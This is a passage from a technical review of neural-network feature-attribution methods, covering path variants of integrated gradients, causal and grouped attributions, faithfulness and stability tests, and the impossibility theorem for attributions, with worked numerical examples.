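Interactions can also reveal effects that cancel. Suppose a network returns a high value when exactly one of two switches is on, and a low value otherwise. With both off as the baseline, integrated gradients assigns zero to each switch whether both are on or both are off. Integrated Hessians shows that when both are on, each switch raises the output and their interaction cancels the increase.

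Janizek and colleagues compared two networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative. One correctly classified "this movie was not bad" as positive and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". The other, simpler network classified it as negative, and most of its interactions were negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad". In a separate test on simulated data with known interactions, they removed the interactions that each method ranked highest and retrained the network. Integrated Hessians did better than most of its competitors. In the main text they write that it beat all of them, but in a caption they make an exception for a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, which was much slower.

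Pairs of features are not always enough either, because they miss interactions within larger groups (*Finding Structure in Language Models*, 2024). A colour image with about 150,000 features also has about 11 billion pairs, far too many for anyone to read.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Training determines how a network behaves on realistic inputs, but its behaviour on other inputs is largely accidental. The four methods depend on its behaviour at different points, some less realistic than others.

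| Method | Points that affect the attributions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | The line from baseline to input | A photograph at a tenth of its brightness |
| Exact Shapley values | Mixtures of baseline and input | A photograph with half of its pixels black |
| DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP | The baseline and the input | An all-black image |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | A root point for each neuron | A combination of hidden values that no photograph produces |

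A camera could take a dim photograph, but mixtures can be less realistic, especially in tabular data, where they might combine a child's age with another person's thirty years of smoking. DeepSHAP never runs the network on such mixtures, but the Shapley values it approximates depend on them. In deep Taylor decomposition, the z⁺-rule lowers only some of the hidden values, so if two neurons always respond to the same edge, the root point may have one active and the other inactive.

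For text, one remedy is to move each point on the line to the nearest real token. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* explains that this is not enough for genetic data because, even when each position has a valid value, the combination may not occur in any person. It instead uses paths through the genotypes of people in the study.

### Paths that bend

For images, researchers have mostly tried replacing the straight line with a curve. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists seven such methods. The choice of path matters only if features interact. If a network is a sum of functions of single features, the slope for each feature depends only on that feature, so every path between the same two points gives the same attributions.

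In one example from *Guided Integrated Gradients*, the output barely changes over the last 70% of the straight line, but the gradient stays large, so irrelevant pixels receive positive and negative attributions that cancel only when summed. To reduce this noise, the method moves only the 10% of pixels with the smallest slopes towards their final values, recomputes the gradient, and repeats with the pixels that have not yet reached those values.

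The result can be very different from an even split. For x₁x₂, the slope in each feature is the value of the other. On the path to (2, 3), x₂ has the greater distance to cover and becomes larger than x₁. Its slope is then the smaller of the two, so x₂ moves all the way to 3 before x₁ moves again. The attributions are therefore (6, 0), and at (3, 2) they are (0, 6).

Guided integrated gradients keeps completeness, dummy and implementation invariance, but loses linearity. For example, take a network that returns x₁x₂ + 10x₂. The attributions are (6, 0) for x₁x₂ alone and (0, 30) for 10x₂ alone, so linearity requires (6, 30) for the sum. In the sum, however, x₁ has the smaller slope from the start and moves first, so the attributions are (0, 36).

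The next table gives AUC scores for how well the attributions identified the pixels people had marked as the object or the lesion. Anchors are points where the guided path has to return to the straight line.

| Images | Edge detector | Straight line | Guided, no anchors | Guided, 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs (Inception) | 0.610 | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 |
| Open Images photographs (ResNet) | 0.606 | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.624 |
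| Retinal photographs | 0.643 | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 |

Without anchors, the guided path did worse on retinal photographs than an edge detector that ignores the network. Staying near the straight line seems to have helped there. The version with 20 anchors was the only one to beat the straight line on all three datasets.

Blur integrated gradients uses a path from a heavily blurred copy of the image to the sharp original. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, argue that a path should only remove information as it moves away from the input, because otherwise an attribution could reflect a feature that the path created. For example, mixing in a noise baseline can create new bright and dark spots. They require that blurring never makes a local bright spot brighter or a local dark spot darker. This requirement and three technical conditions leave Gaussian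 blur as the only option.

The blurring path also shows the level of detail at which the network recognises an object. For a steel arch bridge, most of the attribution came while the image was still quite blurred, but for a Maltese dog it came only near full sharpness. In Xu and colleagues' own tests, the gains over the straight line were modest, with the AUC against human annotations rising from 0.710 with a black baseline to 0.738 on ImageNet, and from 0.828 to 0.831 on retinal photographs. There is more direct evidence from an image of an eggnog carton, where only the blurring path highlighted the label, and the network classified similar containers without a label as water jugs.

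Xu and colleagues deliberately give up symmetry preservation because they think it makes sense only when a feature's position in the input has no meaning. Blurring also breaks affine scale invariance for single pixels, because it averages neighbouring pixels, so changing one pixel's units changes the path. A pixel's value can also change along the path and then return, so the pixel can receive attribution even if its value is the same at both ends. That could be an advantage for the black parts of a killer whale, but it breaks the link between completeness and sensitivity, because the attribution for a change in one pixel can go to others.

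### Paths through a generative model

A third approach learns what realistic images look like and keeps the path among them. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The method then searches for the path between two codes along which the reconstructed images change least, and integrates the classifier's gradient over those images.

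On photographs of pets, this lowered the error from 7.65 to 1.86 in predicting the effects of altering the image. Zaher and colleagues also tested images that an attacker had altered imperceptibly to make their attributions resemble those of another picture. With the VGG-16 classifier, the similarity between the attributions before and after the attack rose from 0.43 with the straight line to 0.87.

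Both comparisons give the new method an advantage. The classifiers had been trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions, so the curved path ran through images similar to their training data, and the attacks targeted the straight line. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks could target their method. They state that the method satisfies completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance, but completeness holds for the reconstructed image rather than the original, and sensitivity can fail for the same reason as with blurring.

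Later methods use diffusion and flow models, which turn noise into images step by step, but even these don't guarantee realism. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, which uses flows, says explicitly that it does not prove its path stays among realistic images.

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* tested whether the curve caused the reported gains, since these methods also replace the black baseline with noise. It used three sets of photographs and two classifiers, and changed one thing at a time. The table shows the number of significant differences in 48 comparisons for each model.

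| Change | Diffusion model: better / no clear difference / worse | Flow model: better / no clear difference / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Straighten the path, same endpoints | 33 / 12 / 3 | 10 / 25 / 13 |
| Then swap the noise baselines between images | 17 / 28 / 3 | 16 / 28 / 4 |
| Replace the whole procedure with a straight line from random noise | 40 / 8 / 0 | 23 / 20 / 5 |

Neither the curve nor matching each image to its own noise gave a consistent benefit. Averaging over straight lines from 16 random noise images did best overall. With the same computation, it beat averaging over 16 random paths from a single noise image in 40 of 48 comparisons.

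Some of the advantage of noise over black may come from the tests, which removed pixels by setting them to the average colour of the training images. That colour is usually close to the middle grey around which the noise varies. This does not affect the strongest evidence against curved paths, which comes from comparing them with straight paths from the same noise. The study did not test paths through autoencoders, so the results of Zaher and colleagues still need a similar check.

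### Features that change together

Partial derivatives and Shapley values with a baseline both change one feature at a time, but in real data some features change together, such as height and weight or the activity of two genes.

There are two ways to define Shapley values. One replaces absent features with values from baselines, which breaks these links between features. The other, conditioning, keeps the links by averaging over real cases that match the present features. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two definitions generally agree only if the features are independent. Suppose the data consist of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in equal numbers. The three networks below return the same output as each other for every real case, but their Shapley values at (1, 1) depend on the definition.

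| Network | Replacement | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 101x₁ − 100x₂ | (101, −100) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Replacement shows which features each network uses, but it depends on cases such as (1, −1) that never occur. Conditioning avoids those cases, so it cannot distinguish the networks. Someone debugging a network therefore needs replacement, while conditioning suits questions about what can be inferred from the features in the population. Conditioning is also harder to compute, because it requires estimating how the absent features depend on every set of present ones. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, averaged over the same two baselines, give the values in the replacement column.

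Neither definition accounts for which features affect which others. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) ask the user for a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each feature to those it affects. They train a simple model to predict each feature from its causes. As the input moves along the line from the baseline, the method splits each feature's change into a part predicted from its causes and a remainder, and credits the predicted part to the causes.

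For example, let F = x₂ and suppose that x₁ causes x₂, with a predicted value of 2x₁. For the input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes 0 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. The causal version attributes 2 to x₁, because the predicted value of x₂ is 2, and the remaining 1 to x₂.

This breaks the dummy axiom, because F does not use x₁. Michiels and colleagues break it on purpose, to find causes further back. Completeness still holds, apart from numerical error. Implementation invariance and linearity hold when all the networks share the same graph and prediction models. Symmetry preservation also requires the two features to have the same causes and effects in the graph. The points on the line are the same as before, so the method does not fix the problem of unrealistic inputs.

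On simulated data, the causal attributions ranked the features at the start of the causal chains almost exactly by their true effects. They took minutes to compute, while causal Shapley values took hours. The method had an advantage in this test because it used the true causal equations instead of learned ones. Michiels and colleagues also tested it without this advantage, on real data. They trained a network to recognise cells that had received interferon, a protein that triggers an immune response, and took the graph from a database of known gene regulation. Their method ranked regulator genes that respond to interferon higher than integrated gradients and DeepSHAP did, but the older methods were better at finding the genes whose activity had changed most.

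Which result is better depends on whether a biologist wants to find the regulators or the genes they regulate. Removing or reversing arrows in the graph made the results worse, but adding arrows did little harm. If the graph omits a common cause of several features, the method attributes that cause's effect to the features. Michiels and colleagues say their method is not meant for debugging a network's peculiar behaviour.

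### Pixels, tokens and larger units

All four methods assign credit to individual inputs, which may be the wrong units. Xu and colleagues argue that a single pixel or moment of sound never matters by itself, because the information is in edges, textures and frequencies. If so, a pixel's attribution describes part of a feature, such as an edge, that the method does not identify.

The choice of units can also change the attributions. Suppose a score is x₁x₂x₃, where each feature is 1 if a token is present and 0 if not, and tokens 2 and 3 are two halves of one word. With all three present, each token has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the word gets 2/3 in total. If the tokenizer had kept the word whole, the word and token 1 would each get 1/2, even though the text is the same.

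The Owen value, a relative of the Shapley value, deals with this by dividing the output first among groups and then within each group. Here it gives the first token 1/2 and each half of the word 1/4, matching the whole-word calculation. The shap library's partition explainer computes Owen values for groups that the user supplies or an algorithm finds. In a test by Michiels and colleagues on simulated gene activity, it performed best among the methods that did not use the causal graph.

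XRAI divides an image into regions of similar appearance and sums the integrated gradients in each. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, this raised the AUC on ImageNet from 0.729 to 0.836 but lowered it on retinal photographs from 0.818 to 0.805. The regions depend only on the image, not on the network. They fit everyday objects well, but small lesions may not follow their borders, and a network may use part of a region or a pattern that crosses several.

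For sound, adding up attributions by frequency can be more informative than adding them up by moment. Xu and colleagues examined a network that labelled recordings of a violin as both "violin" and "music". When they added up the attributions by frequency, the high frequencies supported "violin" and the low ones supported "music", which suggests that the network did not recognise music by first recognising a violin. Adding them up by moment would have combined the high and low frequencies.

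## Testing whether an attribution reflects what the network does

An attribution can satisfy completeness without reflecting what the network does, as the two absurd rules from Montavon and colleagues showed. For f at (3, 1), the equal split gives (0.5, 0.5) and the first-feature rule gives (1, 0). Deep Taylor decomposition's w²- and z⁺-rules give the same two results, respectively, so we can't tell from the values or from a completeness gap of zero whether an attribution came from analyzing the network.

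Researchers test an attribution by changing the input, the weights or the training run and checking whether the attribution predicts the effect or changes as it should.

### A removal test on the running example

Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for f at (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The obvious test is to reset features to their baseline values and see whether the output falls by the amount attributed to them.

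| Features reset | New output | Fall in output | Integrated gradients predicts | Switching off one at a time predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| x₂ | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Integrated gradients is right only about resetting both features, and switching off one feature at a time is right only about resetting one.

Ancona and colleagues turned this comparison into a property called Sensitivity-n. An attribution satisfies it if, for every set S of n features,

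Σ aᵢ over S = F(x) − F(x with the features in S reset)

The property generalises completeness, which is the case where S contains every feature. No pair of attributions can satisfy both Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2 on f, because Sensitivity-1 requires (1, −1), which sums to 0, while Sensitivity-2 requires a sum of 1.

Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compared all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the network is linear, or behaves linearly on the task. Their proof assumes that every nonlinear network has two features whose effects are not additive. This is false for functions such as x₁² + x₂, where integrated gradients correctly predicts the effect of removing any set of features but gradient times input does not. Interaction between features is what makes integrated gradients fail. With the baseline at (2, 0) instead, f is linear over the whole region between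 baseline and input, so the attributions (1, −1) pass for both values of n.

### Sensitivity-n on trained networks

Since a perfect score is usually impossible, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method came to one. For about a thousand inputs from each dataset, they drew 100 random sets of n features, set those features to zero, and computed the correlation between the sum of their attributions and the fall in output. They repeated this for values of n from 1 up to about 80% of the features.

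| Network | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, two architectures with four activation functions each | 97.9% to 99.1% | The ε-rule failed with sigmoid and softplus. In the fully connected tanh network, gradient times input came closest to switching off one feature at a time. |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), convolutional | 80.5% | Switching off one feature at a time did best for single features and worse as n grew, as on every other network. |
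| Photographs, Inception V3 | 95.9% | All the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a removal would raise or lower the score. |
| Film reviews, shallow network | 87.3% | All methods coincided, with the highest possible correlation for almost every n. |
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 87.3% | The Rescale formula diverged from integrated gradients. |

For large sets of features, Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or relevance propagation. In their example of a handwritten zero, removing the pixels that mattered most individually lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing them in the order ranked by integrated gradients lowered it more.

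The digits had values from −1 for the background to 1 for the pen stroke, so setting a pixel to zero turned it mid-grey. "Removing" a background pixel therefore added some ink. The test at a given n also can't detect a failure of completeness, because adding the same amount to every attribution raises the sum for every set of n features equally, which leaves the correlation unchanged. For f with n = 1, even the attributions (11, −10) get a perfect correlation.

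Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues described in Sarpong and Commey's survey, uses the average squared error instead. If the three removals in the table above are equally likely, integrated gradients has an error of 0.17, while (1, −1) and (2, −1) each have 0.33. The lowest possible error is 0.11, for (1.33, −0.67), which sums to 0.67 and so violates completeness. If the test resets only one feature at a time, (1, −1) has no error. The choice of removals therefore partly determines which method scores best.

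### Deletion and insertion

Many image studies test only the ranking of features. A deletion test removes features from the highest attribution to the lowest and records the network's output after each step. An insertion test adds them to a baseline in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion. The area under each output curve gives a single score for each test.

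On f, almost every method discussed so far ranks x₁ above x₂. Deleting the inputs in that order takes the output from 1 to 0 and leaves it there, and inserting them in that order takes it from 0 to 2 and then to 1. The shares (1.5, −0.5), (2, −1) and (1, 0) therefore get identical curves, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

The main objection to deletion is that the score may fall only because the altered inputs are unnatural. This concern helped lead Sundararajan and colleagues to axioms. A network's owner can also exploit such inputs. Slack and colleagues showed that a model could make discriminatory predictions on realistic data but unbiased ones on the artificial inputs that LIME and Kernel SHAP generate, so that the explanations looked harmless.

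### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to deal with the unnatural inputs. It removes the highest-ranked features from every example, trains a new network on what is left, and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained after removing the same number of features at random. Both networks are trained on inputs with gaps, so the gaps should no longer lower accuracy just by being unfamiliar. A companion test, KAR, keeps only the highest-ranked features. Each combination of method and removal level needs its own training run, so researchers have used these tests only on a small scale.

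Sarpong and Commey consider retraining the network after removing features one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness. Retraining controls for unfamiliar inputs, but it tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal and the original network uses only x₁. A correct attribution assigns everything to x₁. When x₁ is removed, the new network learns to use x₂ and is just as accurate, so the correct attribution looks no better than a random one. This could easily happen with photographs, because neighbouring pixels often carry much the same information.

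ROAR is better suited to finding which features contain information about the label that the others lack. This is more useful for deciding what data to collect than for debugging a network.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether an attribution depends at all on what the network has learned. Their first test replaces the trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively. The second trains a network on shuffled labels. The attributions should change in both cases.

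Sarpong and Commey's summary of the published results lists integrated gradients and gradient times input as passing both tests, and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and the ε-rule as passing the first. Guided backpropagation failed both, which fits the finding that it can still produce a recognisable copy of the image when the network's weights are random. The same was found for the z⁺-rule, whose maps also barely depend on the class.

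Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that an attribution reflects what the network does. A rule could use the weights to seed a random number generator, draw a share for each pixel, and scale the shares to the total that completeness requires. Its attributions would change completely whenever the weights changed, but they would explain nothing. A poor result can also mislead. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives zero to every black pixel whatever the weights are, so the maps before and after randomisation always agree at those pixels. This agreement may raise the maps' similarity score and so count against the method.

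### Agreement between methods, and between tests

Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both explanations rank the features in the same order.

This figure should worry anyone who treats the methods as interchangeable, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output in the same units, such as words or pixels, then comparing the baselines and the treatment of absent features, and finally measuring each method's approximation error against a longer run. A disagreement is informative about the methods only if it remains after these checks. Agreement is no better as a test, because the close agreement on the film reviews came from a nearly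 linear network.

Tomsett and colleagues found that popular measures of faithfulness correlate only weakly with one another, and that a method at the top of one ranking is often at the bottom of another. We should expect this, because the results depend heavily on which features a test removes and what it replaces them with.

A more convincing approach is to plant a known signal in the training data. For text classifiers, Bastings and colleagues insert a word that reveals the label, confirm that the trained network relies on it, and check whether each method ranks that word near the top. The test of DeepLIFT on simulated DNA was similar but did not confirm what the network relied on. However, a method may find a planted word and still miss the subtler patterns that a real network uses.

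### Stability in newer benchmarks

Most of these tests date from before 2020. Two works from 2026 focus on whether attributions stay the same when little that matters has changed.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, define an Explanation Reliability Index:

ERI(x) = 1 / (1 + Δ(x))

Here Δ(x) is the average distance between the original attributions and those after a small, ordinary change. The change can be noise in the input, a nearly duplicate feature, a new version of the model, or a shift in the data, including one between consecutive moments in a time series. A score near 1 means that the attributions hardly change. On brain recordings, motion-sensor data, electricity demand in Norway and small photographs, gradient-based and Shapley-based methods were often unstable. Measures of statistical dependence, such as mutual information, were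 more stable, which is not surprising because they describe a whole dataset instead of dividing one output among the input features. The paper includes mutual information only as a reference point.

The running example shows why the index cannot replace a test of faithfulness. Raising x₁ from 3 to 3.1 raises the output of f from 1 to 1.1 and changes integrated gradients from (1.5, −0.5) to about (1.62, −0.52). For this one change, measured by straight-line distance, the index for integrated gradients is 0.89. The equal split is an absurd rule, but it scores better, at 0.93, because it changes only from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.55). The index also depends on the units of the output. If we multiply f by 10, the index for integrated gradients drops to 0.44.

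The condition on duplicate features conflicts with completeness. Suppose the output is the sum of two copies of a reading of 1, with a baseline of zero, so that each copy gets a share of 1. Merging the copies gives one feature with the value 2, and a complete method gives it a share of 2. Sengupta and colleagues compare this share with the 1 that remains after deleting the second copy's share, and count the difference as instability. Adding the two shares would have avoided the problem.

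Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, examine whether feature rankings change when a model is retrained with a new random seed. They rank features by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values, and find unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The cause is correlated features. If one trained model relies more on income and another relies more on the ratio of debt to income, faithful rankings of the two models must order these features differently. A single ranking for both models must misrepresent one of them or declare a tie. In their experiments, averaging over at least 25 models kept reversals below 1% but produced such ties.

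Attributions can change after retraining without any fault in the attribution method, because two models can make nearly the same predictions from different features. Explaining a decision by one model requires the attributions for that model. Averaging attributions across the retrained models is more useful for learning about the data.

### The impossibility theorem

All these tests measure how well attributions do on particular networks. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on what anyone can infer from attributions about how a network would behave if a feature changed, such as whether the output would rise if the feature rose slightly.

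One feature is enough to show the idea. The three networks below all return 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the input, x = 2, so every complete method attributes 1 to the feature.

| Network | Attribution at x = 2 | Output at x = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x)/2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 |
| 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose someone sees only the attribution and answers "the output would rise" with probability p. They are right with probability p about the first network and 1 − p about the third. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who had not seen the attribution.

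The general theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete.
- It is linear, in the sense that if the network is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the share it would get from its own function alone.
- The class of possible networks is moderately rich, so that behaviour near the input doesn't determine the output further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

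The baseline also has to lie outside the range of changes in question, because the construction needs room to bend the function in between.

Bilodeau and colleagues consider tests that use only a network's attributions to choose between two hypotheses about its behaviour. Each test has a lowest probability of choosing correctly among the networks that fit the first hypothesis, and another among those that fit the second. They prove that these two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

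Networks that fit opposite hypotheses can have the same list of attributions, however many features there are. We can build a network as a sum of functions, one for each feature, and give each function any behaviour we like near the input. We can then change that function further from the input so that its total change from the baseline equals any amount we like. Linearity and completeness make that amount the feature's attribution.

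The result applies to integrated gradients and SHAP, and to practical tasks such as detecting reliance on a spurious feature or advising a rejected applicant what to change. Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task concretely and then running the model on inputs with the relevant changes. They find that repeated runs can do better than many attribution methods that are more complicated. In the example above, a single run at 2.5 answers the question. An attribution might still be a sensible way to decide which of 150,000 pixels to test first.

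### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that attributions can fail, but its proof uses networks chosen to make them fail, and training does not produce networks that way. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the argument from the worst case to an average over models, though this average depends on which models one considers plausible.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, examine the richness condition more closely. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone would allow. SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the depth has a known limit. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even if the functions' slopes are bounded, but become informative if there is also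 a limit on how fast the slopes can change.

This supports the view that attributions are more useful for simpler models, but an explanation counts as informative here even if it rules out very little, and only very close to the input. The slopes of a ReLU network also jump at every bend, so the network doesn't meet the condition for gradients. Günther and colleagues suggest supplementing explanations with information about the model's robustness, which seems a practical way to narrow the possibilities.

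A complete attribution was arguably never meant to answer this question. It divides the output's change from the baseline, and does so correctly for all three one-feature networks. In practice, however, people read a positive share as a reason to expect that increasing the feature will increase the output, and the third network shows that this reading can be wrong.

Some methods don't meet the theorem's conditions. The gradient isn't complete, and it distinguishes the three networks, with slopes of 0.5, 0 and −1 at x = 2, but it is reliable only for very small changes. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method that learns scores for a language model's internal components, and shows that the method is neither complete nor linear. Only the differences between the scores matter, so adding 5 to all of them changes their sum but nothing else. Being exempt from the theorem doesn't show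 that a method works. The average-output shares of Taimeskhanov and Garreau, which need not be complete, are 1 for all three networks and so don't distinguish between them either.

Later papers sometimes misstate the result. Caraker and colleagues write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but integrated gradients satisfies both. Sarpong and Commey take the theorem to mean that methods must disagree, but every complete method gives the same attributions for the three networks above, and those attributions still don't help predict what happens at 2.5.

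### What a study should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, which they do not present as an established standard. The last column applies it to integrated gradients on the running example.

| Item | What to report | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model and the output explained | The output of f at (3, 1), which is 1 |
| 2 | The features, and any grouping or processing for display | x₁ and x₂, with signs kept |
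| 3 | The baseline or background | (0, 0) |
| 4 | What it means for a feature to be absent | It has the value 0 |
| 5 | The path or sampling method | Straight line |
| 6 | Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | Completeness and symmetry preservation hold; demand monotonicity can fail |
| 7 | Approximation error, number of samples and random seeds | None; the integral is exact |
| 8 | Results of a randomisation test | Changing the weight on x₂ from −1 to 1 gives (2.25, 0.75) |
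| 9 | A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Off by 0.5 for each single removal; raising x₁ by 0.1 moves the attributions by 0.13 |
| 10 | Known weaknesses that apply | With the baseline at (2, 0), the attributions are (1, −1) |

Items 1 to 5 and item 7 are the most valuable, because without them nobody can reproduce the numbers or tell what is being compared. The results for items 8 and 9 also need the test details, since a different replacement value or set of removals could reverse them.

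The checklist leaves out the decision that the attribution is supposed to inform. As Bilodeau and colleagues advise, a study should also state the question behind that decision and, where possible, answer it by running the model. If the question is what f would output without x₂, the attribution of −0.5 suggests that the output would rise to 1.5, but running the network at (3, 0) gives 2.
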